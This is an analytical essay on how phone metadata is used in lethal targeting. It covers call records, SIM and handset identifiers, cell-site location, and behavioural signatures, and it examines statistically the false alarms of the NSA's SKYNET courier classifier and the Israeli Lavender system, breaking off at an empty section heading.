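# Phone metadata and mistaken identity in lethal targeting

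## Phone records, phone identifiers and the claims a strike depends on

Phone metadata records which number called which, when, for how long and from roughly where, but not the content of the communication. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have used it in lethal operations to work out who belongs to an armed group and to find people they have already decided to kill. Much of the public discussion goes back to Michael Hayden's remark, in a debate at Johns Hopkins University on 1 April 2014, that "we kill people based on metadata." Hayden, a retired general, ran the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, from 1999 to 2005 and later ran the CIA.

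People who quote Hayden's remark often leave out the words that followed: "But that's not what we do with this metadata." According to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*, the law professor David Cole had just quoted a former NSA lawyer as saying that with enough metadata "you don't really need content". Hayden agreed, then defended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) reports him saying that the agency kept the records in a "lockbox", could search them only under strict limits, and did not use them to chart anyone's social network or habits. *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security*, Jeffery's (2014) student newspaper account of the evening, reports Hayden's figure that 288 "seed numbers" had led to more than 6,000 US numbers.

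Hayden made this concession in passing, in an argument about domestic privacy. It is good evidence that the United States has killed people with the help of metadata, since he was in a position to know. It doesn't show how much other evidence was used alongside the metadata, and "based on" could refer to either of the two jobs. The United States has used metadata for the finding job since at least late 2001. Nextgov's *How the NSA Is Using Cell Phone Data to Drone Civilians* (2013), drawing on the Washington Post, describes a Navy SEAL asking an NSA analyst for a phone's live location and saying, "We just want you to find the phone!" Until then, the usual purpose of locating a phone had been to listen in on it.

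### What a call record contains

Phone companies keep call detail records mainly for billing. Formats vary, but according to *Recommendations for Historical Cell Site Analysis* (2025), by the US forensic science group SWGDE, the basic contents are the same everywhere: the date and time, the two numbers, the duration, and the cell site and sector (the mast and the part of the surrounding area that one antenna covers). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Secondary Order* of 2013 required the phone company Verizon to give such records to the NSA every day. Its definition of "telephony metadata" includes the numbers, the identities of the SIM and the handset, and the time and duration of the call, but excludes the call's content and the subscriber's name and address.

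The name therefore has to come from another source, often the phone company's customer file. NIST's *Guidelines on Mobile Device Forensics* lists the customer, the person who pays and the person who uses the phone as separate entries in a typical file, because they may be three different people. People can also buy prepaid phones over the counter without giving a name.

Some records don't reflect anything a person did. Jon Heathcote of Staffordshire Police writes in technical notes for British forces that networks also log incoming texts, unanswered calls and automatic data sessions (Heathcote (2025), in *Supplementary Technical Notes for Cell Site Analysis for Geolocation (Technical Glossary)*). A phone left in a drawer therefore keeps producing records. SWGDE also warns that a single set of records can mix time zones, which matters when an analyst wants to show that two phones met. Even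 when the times are correct, Heathcote says only that two phones using cells in a similar area at a similar time could have been together.

### Number, SIM and handset

A phone on a network has three identifiers that matter here: the MSISDN, which is the phone number; the IMSI, which identifies the SIM; and the IMEI, which identifies the handset. ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, requires a unique IMSI for each mobile subscriber, meaning an account and not necessarily a person. When an intelligence agency collects and files records under one of these identifiers, it calls the identifier a selector.

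The three are easily separated. NIST explains that moving a SIM to another compatible handset moves the subscriber's identity with it. Customers can also keep their number when they change network, which 3GPP, the mobile standards body, calls number portability; the new network supplies a new IMSI. CEPT, the association of European regulators, describes embedded SIMs that an operator can reprogram remotely, so the IMSI can change without anyone swapping a card.

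| What happens | Number (MSISDN) | SIM (IMSI) | Handset (IMEI) | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner moves the SIM to a new handset | same | same | new | same |
| Owner gives the SIM to a cousin, who has a handset | same | same | new | new |
| Owner puts a new SIM in the old handset | new | new | same | same |
| Owner sells the handset without its SIM | new | new | same | new |
| Owner changes network and keeps the number | same | new | same | same |
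| Owner lends the whole phone | same | same | same | new |

Phone companies do not record the information in the last column, and without it several of these cases look the same. An owner who buys a new handset leaves the same trace as one who gives the SIM away, and an owner who buys a new SIM leaves the same trace as one who sells the handset. Lending the whole phone does not change the identifiers. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs other evidence, such as a recognised voice, a witness, or a sudden change in whom the user calls.

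### Locating the phone

The least precise way to locate a phone is by its serving cell, the one that carried the call. Heathcote gives typical ranges of 1 to 20 kilometres for large outdoor cells, 500 metres to 1 kilometre for smaller street-level ones, and 10 to 20 metres for the smallest indoor units, but says nobody should cite these figures in evidence because surveyors have found cells with longer and shorter ranges. On the old 2G networks the ordinary limit is 35 kilometres. Most masts split their surroundings into three sectors of about 120 degrees, so a phone using a sector that reaches 10 kilometres could be anywhere in roughly 105 square kilometres, compared with about one square kilometre for a sector that reaches 1 kilometre. A phone does not always use the nearest mast, because a hill or building may block the signal or the network may move the phone to another cell to spread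 its load.

Triangulation uses several masts at once to locate a phone. If the phone connects to several cells in a short time, it must have been in or near the area where their coverage overlaps. Heathcote says this sometimes narrows the area to less than 100 metres across. Networks can also calculate the phone's distance from a mast by timing the signal's trip to the handset and back. When police ask a phone company for a live position, the company gives a latitude and longitude with a margin of error. SWGDE insists on mapping that margin, because the point alone is not a valid result. All these locations become less accurate when the network deteriorates. In a 2024 review of the Israeli military's digital tools, Human Rights Watch argues that power cuts and damage to the phone system in Gaza made tower-based locations there even less accurate.

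With GPS, the handset computes its own position from satellite signals, usually to within about five metres under an open sky, and an app or the network then has to pass that position on. SS8's *Extending Investigators’ Reach with High-Accuracy Location Intelligence* notes that the user can switch GPS off, that the handset needs a clear line to the satellites, and that the operating system tries to limit GPS use to save power. SS8 sells investigators an alternative, so it has an interest in stressing these weaknesses, but none of them is controversial. Human Rights Watch judges that neither cell towers nor GPS alone can locate a phone accurately enough for a precision attack. It gives no figure in metres, and its judgment about GPS is more plausible indoors or among tall buildings than in an open field.

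In February 2014 Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald reported in The Intercept that US drones and other aircraft carried devices that imitate a phone tower and force a chosen phone to connect. Their sources were an anonymous former drone operator from the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the military's manhunting headquarters, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The aircraft circles, and the device locates the SIM or handset to within 30 feet, about 9 metres. Bruce Schneier's *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location* explains that the device can do this by repeatedly measuring the signal's strength from different points on the circle and inferring a distance each time.

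A circle with a radius of 30 feet covers about 260 square metres, which is very good for a radio measurement but large enough to include a family home and everybody in it. Schneier notes that people can defeat the method by switching off their phones or swapping SIM cards with colleagues. After a swap, the aircraft finds the card in somebody else's pocket. More accuracy does not solve this problem, because location analysis, in Heathcote's words, "cannot place a device in a person's hands".

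### Named targets and signature strikes

In a strike on a named person, the attacker looks for a particular individual. Under Barack Obama, the names could reach the president himself. Common Dreams (2012) recounts a New York Times article in which he pored over biographies of terrorist suspects, known as "baseball cards". In a signature strike, the attacker does not know who the people are and picks them because their behaviour, as seen in drone video, phone records or both, fits a pattern it treats as a sign that someone is a militant.

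In a strike on a named target, the phone serves mainly to locate him, and the case against him may rest on other evidence. In a signature strike that relies on phone records, the records are also part of the case. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a scoring system such as the NSA's SKYNET experiment or the Israeli military's Lavender can first pick someone out by pattern, and that person is then hunted by name or number. A strike on a named man can also kill someone who has not been identified. The former JSOC operator told The Intercept, "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones".

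### Five claims about one phone

To justify a phone-based strike on a named man, an agency has to be right about five separate claims. In an invented example, a phone has been in one village at night and in a border town at weekends for six months, and someone has used it to call two known fighters most weeks. Analysts attribute the phone to a man called Yusuf, whom they list as a fighter, and place it now in the second house on a lane. In each row below, one claim is false and the other four are true.

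| Claim | How it alone is false | Who is hit |
|---|---|---|
| **Single user:** one person made these records | Yusuf shares the phone with his brother Adel, who made the weekend trips | Yusuf, a fighter, on evidence that is partly about Adel |
| **Identity:** that person is Yusuf | Yusuf bought the SIM, but Adel, a teacher, has used it from the first day | Adel |
| **Status:** Yusuf is a fighter | Yusuf mends motorcycles, and the two fighters are customers | Yusuf, a civilian |
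| **Possession:** the usual user has the phone now | Yusuf lent it to his son this morning | The son |
| **Position:** the phone is in the second house | The phone is next door | The people in the second house |

The mechanic's case is a status error, because the agency has the right man but is wrong about what he is. The cases of Adel and the son are misattributions, lasting six months and one morning respectively. The shared phone is also misattributed, but only on weekends. That case is harder to classify because the strike hits the intended man, yet part of the reason for killing him was his brother's travel. If Yusuf, like the mechanic, had not been a fighter, his brother's trips might have made him look like one.

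The claims also multiply. The probability that all five are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on down the list:

P(all five) = P(single user) × P(identity | single user) × P(status | both of those) × P(possession | those three) × P(position | those four)

If each of the five factors were 95%, a figure used only for illustration, their product would be about 77%. At 90% each, it would be about 59%. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so if the analysts are only 60% sure that the user is Yusuf, their overall confidence can't exceed 60%, even if they know exactly where the handset is. In a signature strike, the identity claim drops out because the target isn't a named person, and much more depends on the claim about the target's status. The laws of war govern how much doubt an attacker may accept.

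The claims also go out of date at different speeds. Months of records can help show who usually uses a phone and whether that person is a fighter. Old records are poor evidence of who has the phone now or where it is, because both can change in a minute.

### Who does what

The collector gathers the records and locates the phone. In the American programme the collector was largely the NSA, which worked with the CIA on drone strikes, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in JURIST's *Documents reveal NSA involvement in US targeted killing program* (2013). The Intercept quotes "We Track 'Em, You Whack 'Em" as the motto of Geo Cell, the NSA unit that tracked phones.

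Analysts use the records to make the single-user, identity and status claims, which are the basis for a nomination, the proposal that someone become a target. The former operator says they assembled a target's voice, friends, commander and subordinates into a "matrix" that was not always correct. Software can now do part of this work. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case built on technology that militaries use, a SIM enters a watched area. A system matches it to a name through the phone company's registration data and scores the named man seven out of ten for membership of the enemy army. An analyst with three minutes to review the evidence confirms the score, and command signs off without anyone having asked who is carrying the phone.

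The approver consents to the strike. The former operator told The Intercept that, as of May 2013, Obama had authorised strikes on 16 people in Yemen and five in Somalia, and that each authorisation lasted 60 days before it needed review. An approver can therefore weigh claims that change slowly, such as who the man is and what he does. Claims that change quickly can't yet be made when the president signs, because the strike may be weeks away.

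The military calls the targeting sequence "find, fix, finish." In Yemen, the operator said, the phone signal was the find, the drone's camera the fix and the missile the finish. The crew can see where the missile will land but may know very little about why that target was chosen. Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force drone sensor operator, told The Intercept that crews were never told which agency's intelligence they were acting on.

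In this arrangement, no one is clearly responsible for confirming who has the phone. A National Security Council spokesperson told The Intercept that US assessments never rested on a single piece of information, but would not say whether strikes ever went ahead without human sources. The former operator said Geo Cell sometimes helped with strikes without knowing whether the person carrying the phone was the intended target.

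## Behaviour treated as a sign of militancy

To judge whether a phone's user is a militant, analysts use the phone's records to calculate features, such as the number of cell towers the phone used in a week. They then look for a behavioural signature, the kind of pattern that signature strikes rely on.

A feature is only useful if it is more common among militants than among everyone else. The likelihood ratio measures this:

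likelihood ratio = share of militants who show the feature ÷ share of other people who show it

Suppose 30% of militants and 3% of other people change their handset in a given month. The ratio of these rates is 10, so a change of handset multiplies the odds that the user is a militant by ten. If the rate is 30% in both groups, the ratio is 1 and a change of handset leaves the odds unchanged. An agency that studies only militants learns how often they change handsets. It also needs the rate among other people, which depends on how civilians live in that place at that time.

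Most public knowledge of these features comes from two leaked NSA presentations and a book. Both presentations describe SKYNET, an NSA project that searched phone records from Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. The slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) deal mainly with travel, and those in the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) with machine learning. Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, published the book in 2021 under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) lists three features from the book's guide to building a "target machine".

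| Type of evidence | SKYNET slides | Sariel's book |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and devices | Low use; incoming calls only; average daily incoming calls; only texts and zero-duration calls; five or fewer contacts; "excessive" SIM or handset swapping; frequent power-downs | Changing phones every few months |
| Movement | Number of different cells used; places visited in a set period; repeated visits to places of interest; travel on particular days; overnight trips; airports and foreign countries; a permanent move; travelling companions; routes similar to a suspect's | Changing address frequently |
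| Contacts | One or two steps from a suspect; contacts in common; whom a traveller calls on arrival | Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant |

Both lists are partial. The NSA's courier slides refer to 80 features but name only a few, and Sariel writes of "hundreds and thousands". Nobody has published the features used by Lavender, the Israeli system that rated people in Gaza by their likeness to known militants, so the examples in Sariel's book are the closest public guide to them. Sariel also expects the machine to find more features itself after people have chosen the first ones. An analyst reviewing one of those later features could examine the correlation, but there may be no human reasoning behind it to check.

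### Call patterns

The daily average is a phone's incoming calls divided by the number of days. The incoming share is its incoming calls divided by all its calls, so a phone that only receives calls has a share of 100%. Software measures swapping by counting the handsets a SIM has appeared in, or the SIMs a handset has held. Power-downs can be detected because a phone normally signals the network when it is switching off.

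An analyst would care about such behaviour because a courier who fears interception may keep a phone only to receive instructions, switch it off between jobs and change SIMs to avoid being tracked. According to an article on cur.at, changing SIMs can backfire because the handset keeps its own identifier, which links the old SIM to the new one. The slides don't show how the NSA detected a change of handset, but the article's guess is that the user's location and social network stayed the same, which revealed the change.

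One of The Intercept's travel slides lists phones seen going between Peshawar and Lahore from 1 to 4 November 2011. It describes one type of user as having five or fewer contacts, low use, and only texts and zero-duration calls. This could describe a careful courier, but it also describes a labourer with no credit. Where only the caller pays, he can receive calls for free, and to talk to someone he rings once and hangs up so that they will call him back. The network logs his attempt as a zero-duration call.

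Other innocent people also fit the device features. A phone repairer may put dozens of SIMs in one handset to test it. A journalist may switch a phone off before meeting a source, for much the same reason as a courier would. In places with long power cuts, flat batteries cause thousands of power-downs. Families who share one good handset and own several SIMs also appear to do "excessive swapping", but only if several people's swaps are mistaken for one person's habit.

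The features in this group describe more than one type of person. Anwar and Klonowska (2025), in *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects*, read the slides as showing that the known couriers made more outgoing calls a day than typical Pakistani users. Someone who makes many outgoing calls can't also be an incoming-only user. A classifier can handle this by learning several profiles at once, but each added profile matches additional civilians.

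### Movement

The simplest measure of movement is the number of different cells a phone has used. According to the NSA's courier slides, couriers used more cells than typical Pakistani users, which the NSA took to mean that couriers travelled more. The count depends on the network as well as the journey. A taxi driver who crosses 10 kilometres of a city where each cell reaches 500 metres may use ten or more cells, while a farmer who drives the same distance within one large rural cell may use only one.

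The Intercept's travel slides describe turning each phone's record into a "travel phrase", a searchable string of the places it visited in a set period. The slides include searches for people who went from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, people who travel to or from Peshawar every other Sunday, and people who visit Akora Khattak periodically and also travel between Peshawar and Lahore. Many Taliban leaders attended a seminary in Akora Khattak, so the last search makes some sense. But the town is also on the old trunk road between the two cities, and a bus driver on that road passes through it on every trip.

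A search for regular travel also picks out long-distance drivers, traders who go to a weekly market, aid workers who make fortnightly rounds, and reporters. SKYNET gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera bureau chief. Regular travel is weak evidence of a secret purpose, since people who travel for work are usually more regular than people with something to hide.

The slides also describe searches for people who meet or travel with a suspect. Meetings are inferred from phones that used the same cell as the possible courier at the same time, and companions, called "sidekicks", from pairs travelling together to the destination city. Sharing a cell doesn't show that two people met, as Heathcote's caution about two phones in the same area implies. Sharing a whole journey is better evidence, but bus passengers do this by chance. A bus with 50 passengers, each carrying a phone,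 contains 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs of people who appear to be travelling together, and a courier on board would appear to have 49 companions. One question in the slides is whether the same phones meet at the destination "consistently". That test would remove most chance fellow passengers, but not the driver or a stallholder who takes the same bus every Sunday.

### Contacts

Contact evidence is a person's links to known militants, taken as a sign that the person is one too. These links are measured in hops. Someone who has called a suspect is one hop away, and someone who has called that person is two hops away. In the travel slides published by The Intercept, being one or two hops from a suspect counts as "unusual behavior". The NSA's courier classifier did not trace calls outward from known phones, because it was meant to find strangers who used their phones in similar ways. So only some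 of the work done under the name SKYNET was guilt by association.

Contact with a fighter is some evidence of militancy, because fighters contact other members of their group to take orders, report back and arrange supplies. But they also call family and shopkeepers, and a fighter may well call home more often than he calls his commander. Software that counts hops between phones does not distinguish between these kinds of call.

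In an invented example, Karim is the only known fighter. His phone shows calls with Hamid, a fighter who is on nobody's list; Karim's sister Salma, a nurse; and Omar, a grocer. Hamid calls one other fighter, Salma calls four colleagues at her clinic, and Omar calls five customers. There are no other calls.

Two of the 13 people within two hops of Karim are fighters. An analyst might try to improve on this by looking for the people who connect the others. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* lists "betweenness" among the things that network software measures. In this small network, a person's betweenness is the number of pairs of other people who are connected only through that person.

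| Person | Who they are | Direct contacts | Pairs connected through them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karim | Known fighter | 3 | 52 |
| Omar | Grocer | 6 | 50 |
| Salma | Karim's sister, a nurse | 5 | 42 |
| Hamid | Unlisted fighter | 2 | 12 |

The software ranks Omar, the grocer, almost as high as Karim and far above Hamid. Omar is central because many people buy food from him, as they do from any grocer. The NSA had the same problem in the United States after 2001, when a secret program called Stellar Wind searched phone records for possible hubs of terrorist networks. According to CorpWatch, the hubs often turned out to be takeaway restaurants, and the FBI called them "Pizza Hut cases". Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, estimated that 99% of the program's tips came to nothing.

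Suspicion then spreads from the people it first reaches. A tradecraft slide published by The Intercept tells analysts to look for common contacts and then repeat the procedure with the phones they find. If they do this with Salma, her four colleagues are now one hop from a suspect. If each colleague has five other contacts, 20 more people are two hops away, and the only thing connecting them to the war is a nurse's brother. In general, if everyone has *k* contacts and no two people share any, the number of people within two hops is

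*k* + *k*(*k* − 1) = *k*²

which comes to 1,600 people for 40 contacts each. In real life families and workplaces share many contacts, so the total is smaller. The overlap creates a different problem, because a cousin who talks to five of a fighter's relatives then has five separate paths to him and can look more deeply involved than a fighter who talks only to his commander.

Group chats spread suspicion even faster. If a neighbourhood has a WhatsApp group of 200 people for news of water deliveries and one member is a known militant, the other 199 all have the feature described in Sariel's book, sharing a group with a known militant, even if they have never exchanged a message with him.

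Public employees are especially at risk of being mistaken for militants where an armed group also governs. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled those of known operatives. In Gaza, a police officer and a fighter might both call the same Hamas officials. After an air strike, a rescue worker's phone becomes busier and moves towards the site, and surviving fighters' phones may do the same.

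In September 2010 a NATO air strike in Afghanistan killed Zabet Amanullah, who was travelling in the election convoy of his nephew, a parliamentary candidate. NATO forces announced that they had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow governor of Takhar province. CorpWatch reports that a detainee had given interrogators a phone number as Amin's, and that analysts then mapped the calls made from that phone and by the people it had contacted. The map included the real Amin and some of the most important people in the province. This looked to the analysts like a shadow governor's network, but a prominent local politician would know the same people, so the map could not show that they had the wrong man.

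### How war changes ordinary behaviour

Two of the three signs of militancy in Sariel's book are changing phones and changing address. In peacetime, a person who does both every few months is fairly unusual. In war, people break, lose and leave behind their phones, and they move because their homes have been bombed. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," an intelligence source told +972 Magazine, adding that people hand their phones to a friend or a wife. The denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a non-militant shows the behaviour, has therefore risen. The figures below are invented.

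| Feature | Militants | Other people | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed phone in three months, before the war | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Changed phone in three months, during the war | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Changed address in three months, before the war | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| Changed address in three months, during the war | 80% | 80% | 1 |

If a system learned the peacetime ratios and treats the two features as independent, it multiplies them and assigns a person who has changed both phone and address 80 times the ordinary odds of being a militant. Under the same assumption, the correct wartime multiplier is 1.2. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because one event, such as losing a house, can cause both changes. The same event can lead to overnight trips, use of more network cells and a permanent move, all of which are features in the SKYNET slides. A system that used all these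 features would count one event as several pieces of evidence.

The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that Ali, an IT technician in Gaza City, fled across the city to live with his aunt after a bomb hit his neighbourhood in October 2024. Two weeks later, shortly before midnight, a drone strike landed within about 20 metres of him while he was on her roof, looking for a stronger signal and uploading files through a VPN, which hides a user's internet traffic. In that short time he had, for ordinary reasons, changed address, begun connecting to different cell towers at night and developed an unusual pattern of internet use. His account does not show what the attackers were aiming at.

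Some systems also look for departures from a person's own routine, according to *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (Bulos, 2026), a Los Angeles Times report from Lebanon. This avoids comparing people whose routines differ, such as a farmer and a taxi driver, but it depends on each person having a stable routine. When the school, the market and the road to work all close in the same week, everybody's routine changes.

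An agency could retrain its system on recent records, but it would need recent examples of known militants and known civilians, and both are hard to confirm during the fighting. Militants also change their behaviour. Bulos reports that Hezbollah has moved to smaller units and more secure communications since the war resumed, so its members' old records may be a poor guide to how they behave now.

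### The case for these features and Badalič's objection

The strongest argument for using such features is that armed groups have needs that produce habits. A courier, for example, has to travel, and someone has to tell him when. A slide published by The Intercept outlines a courier route "as described by the targets", which suggests that the NSA started from what people had said about the route and then looked for phones that followed it. Jutta Weber, a researcher cited by Anwar and Klonowska, criticises the link between such patterns and terrorism as arbitrary, which goes too far in at least this case.

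A pattern can also be useful even if it is too unreliable to justify killing someone. If a search reduces millions of phones to a few hundred, analysts can examine each one by other means, and most of the errors need not cause harm. The travel slides include a "human in the loop" to evaluate the reports. Just Security thinks the United States more likely used metadata analysis as one of several sources than let a program like SKYNET choose targets alone. *Social network analysis and counterterrorism* (Moncrieff, Kilibarda and Gaggioli Gasteyger, 2024) also finds network analysis valuable for understanding how armed groups are organised and how strong the relations between their factions are.

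This defence depends on what happens after the search. An FBI agent who follows a mistaken tip to a pizza restaurant loses an afternoon. Michael Moncrieff makes a similar comparison in *Preventive drone attacks based on digital traces are a grey area*, a Swiss National Science Foundation article about the study. He says police can use a network to find suspects and then question them, whereas a drone strike is final. The article also reports that American veterans of Afghanistan described people being targeted solely because they had been in a terrorist's company. It cites unnamed experts who say that network analysis contributed "at least partially" to 90% of drone attacks, which could mean anything from providing a first lead to making the whole case.

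The later check also has to be independent of the first. Suppose analysts flag a trader for his weekly trips, then treat it as confirmation that he sleeps away from home and his phone connects to many cell towers. All three observations come from the same trips. A witness who knows what he sells would provide independent evidence.

Vasja Badalič, a criminologist at Slovenia's Institute of Criminology, told Bulos that fighters' relatives and people who handle a group's propaganda or money are not combatants, but that the system classifies them as combatants because they have similar communication patterns. Better checking of the phone data would not solve this problem, because the data may correctly show that a group's bookkeeper talks to its commanders every day or that a fighter's mother is in direct contact with him. Badalič had already argued in *Automating the Target Selection Process*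 (2021) that the US military's selection criteria were too broad to separate civilians from combatants, and that adding artificial intelligence did not fix this.

Phone records may do little to establish a person's role, as the case of Ahmad Turmus shows. Israel killed Turmus, who was 62, in southern Lebanon in February 2026. His family told Bulos that he was a former fighter who had become a liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of his village, where he worked with repair and civil defence crews. Israel said he was working on "military and financial matters" to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure. One of his sons had died as a Hezbollah fighter, and another was wounded in the 2024 pager attacks. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows why he was selected. Calls to Hezbollah officials, repair crews and his own sons would fit either account of his job.

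More data could separate the groups if they behave differently in a way that phone data can show. A bookkeeper, for example, does not spend his nights at a rocket site. Where the data shows no such difference, a stricter threshold, the score above which the system flags a person, doesn't help. In the network around Karim, any betweenness threshold low enough to flag Hamid, who scores 12, also flags the nurse, who scores 42, and the grocer, who scores 50.

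## The SKYNET experiment and its false alarms

The NSA's courier slides, dated 5 June 2012, contain the most detailed public test of a classifier for finding militants in phone records. The analysts began with "a handful" of selectors used by couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and tested whether software could find other phones used in the same way. They searched about 55 million selectors, all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

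Someone with three SIMs could appear in the search three times, but retellings often count each selector as a person. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, for example, describes the program as scoring 55 million users.

### The centroid and the random forest

The analysts measured 80 features of each selector's calls and travel. Their first detector averaged the known couriers' values on every feature to get a point called the centroid, then gave higher scores to selectors closer to that point.

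An average can poorly describe the people it is based on. If one courier makes 20 calls a day and never leaves town, and another makes no calls and travels every week, they average ten calls a day and a trip every fortnight, a pattern that might fit a shopkeeper. The NSA's couriers did vary. The slides put them in two groups, "local comms" and "remote comms", and a chart based on all 80 features shows that the groups only "mostly" stay together.

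In early trials the centroid had an equal error rate of 10–20%, meaning that at the threshold where the two rates were equal, it missed 10–20% of couriers and wrongly flagged 10–20% of other people. It did much worse against a more realistic comparison group, made up of phones that had been seen in Pakistan but not outside the region and that did not belong to the United States or its four closest intelligence partners. The couriers were the same, so the earlier result had depended on an easier comparison group.

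The analysts then tried a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the phone used more than 30 cells in a week. The software builds each tree from a random part of the training data, and a phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. Different branches can identify different kinds of courier, so the couriers don't all have to resemble one average. In the slides' results table, the forest uses features labelled "outgoing", apparently those calculated from the phone's own calls and texts.

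### The test on seven couriers

The analysts had seven known courier phones, each identified by its phone number and SIM. They left out one phone at a time, trained the classifier on the other six, and checked how highly it scored the missing one. For comparison they used 100,000 selectors drawn at random from Pakistan, all of which they assumed belonged to innocent people.

The analysts then set the threshold so that the classifier missed half the couriers, and counted how many of the random phones scored above it. The random forest flagged 0.18% of them, or about 180 phones. After they added more courier selectors to the training data, the rate fell to 0.008%, or about eight phones. The results table in the NSA slides also has three other measures.

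| Method | False alarm rate, half the couriers missed | Mean reciprocal rank | Tasked selectors in top 500 | Tasked selectors in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given | not given |
| Centroid, outgoing features | 43% | 1/27,000 | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
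| Random forest, added selectors | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

The mean reciprocal rank measures how near the top of the list the hidden couriers ranked. It averages their scores, with second place scoring 1/2 and tenth place 1/10. After running the forest on all 55 million selectors, the analysts counted the "tasked" ones, which the NSA had already chosen for surveillance.

The random forest raised far fewer false alarms than the centroid method, which at the same miss rate would have flagged at least 11 million phones in Pakistan.

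### How many flagged phones would belong to couriers

A false alarm rate of 0.008% sounds tiny, but 0.008% of 55 million is 4,400 phones. To find the precision, the share of flagged phones that really are couriers', one also needs the number of true couriers:

precision = couriers found ÷ (couriers found + false alarms)

Nobody outside the NSA knows how many courier phones there were, and the NSA may not have known either. The table shows the result for three possible numbers, with the classifier finding half of the phones in each case.

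| Courier phones among the 55 million | Found | False alarms at 0.008% | Precision at 0.008% | Precision at 0.18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4,400 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4,400 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,400 | 53% | 5% |

The classifier flags 50% of couriers' phones and 0.008% of other phones. That is a likelihood ratio of 6,250, which is strong by ordinary standards, and no single habit in a phone record is likely to come close to it. But if there are 1,000 courier phones, the odds that a random phone belongs to a courier are about 1 to 55,000. Multiplying those odds by 6,250 gives about 1 to 9, so roughly nine in ten flagged phones belong to people who aren't couriers.

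Half the flagged phones would belong to couriers only if the population included about 8,800 courier phones. That seems far too many for a leadership in hiding, which has good reason to trust few people with its messages. The first two rows are probably closer to the truth than the third.

An agency can rank the phones by score and examine only the first few hundred, as the analysts did with the top 500, rather than act on everyone above this threshold. Examining 500 phones can produce no more than 500 false alarms, but it improves precision only if the couriers are concentrated at the very top.

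If there were only 100 courier phones, even a perfect ranking would leave 400 wrong phones in the top 500, so precision couldn't exceed 20%. With 1,000 courier phones, precision could reach 100%. But if the order within the flagged group were random, the top 500 would contain only about 50 couriers, the same 10% as before.

The seven-courier test can't show which of these is closer to the truth. The top 500 out of 55 million is about one phone in 110,000, so a sample of 100,000 random phones would contain, on average, fewer than one false alarm at that threshold. A shorter list also misses more couriers. If there were 1,000 courier phones, a list of 500 would leave out at least half of them, however good the ranking.

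Finding one courier in every ten phones flagged, out of 55 million searched, is an excellent result for an analyst deciding which phones to study next. If the same list were used to choose whom to kill, nine out of ten targets would be the wrong people.

### Problems with the test

All of these calculations assume that the NSA's error rates are accurate, but the evidence for them is thin. With only seven couriers, a 50% miss rate falls between missing three and missing four. If a classifier finds four out of seven, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90% (the 95% confidence interval). The 0.008% false alarm rate is based on about eight phones, so the true rate could plausibly be half or twice as large. That would put the number of false alarms in the full population anywhere between about 1,900 and 8,700.

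The seven pairs may represent fewer than seven people. If one courier owned two SIMs, removing one would leave the other in the training data, and the classifier would only have to recognise the same man again. The slides don't show whether this happened.

The mean reciprocal rank has a similar weakness. If it is the average over the seven pairs, a result of 1/9.9 means that the seven scores added up to about 0.7, so none of the couriers ranked first. One courier in second place and one in fifth would account for almost all of that total, even if the other five were far down the list. The measure also got worse, from 1/9.9 to 1/14, when the analysts added training data. Their closing slide gives the later version's lower false alarm rate alongside a reciprocal rank of about 1/10, which is closer to the earlier version's result.

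Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, became the best-known critic of the test. In Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, which draws on his interview with Ars Technica, he objects that the NSA had very few known terrorists to train and test the model on, and that if it used the same records for training and testing, its assessment of the model was worthless.

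The NSA avoided this mistake with the couriers, since it held each pair out. The slides are less clear about the innocent phones. They describe the classifier as learning to tell couriers from other Pakistanis "using 100k random selectors", and the results table also refers to 100,000 test selectors. If these were the same phones, the forest had already learned to label them innocent, and its false alarm rate on new phones would be higher, perhaps much higher. The NSA could have checked this directly by counting how many of the 55 million scored above the threshold, but the slides don't give that number.

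The NSA's analysts assumed every random phone was innocent, which made the classifier look worse than it was, because any real courier in the sample who scored highly counted as a false alarm. If Pakistan had 1,000 courier phones, a sample of 100,000 would contain about two, too few to matter much. If it had 10,000, the sample would contain about 18, and finding half of them would account for all eight supposed false alarms. In that case, the 53% in the table is too low.

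Ball's criticism was milder in SC Magazine. He said that the random forest is a good algorithm but that the NSA's training data was insufficient and unrepresentative, and its validation was inadequate. The data may have been unrepresentative because the only known couriers in it were ones the NSA had identified, and a more careful courier might use his phone quite differently.

### The added training selectors

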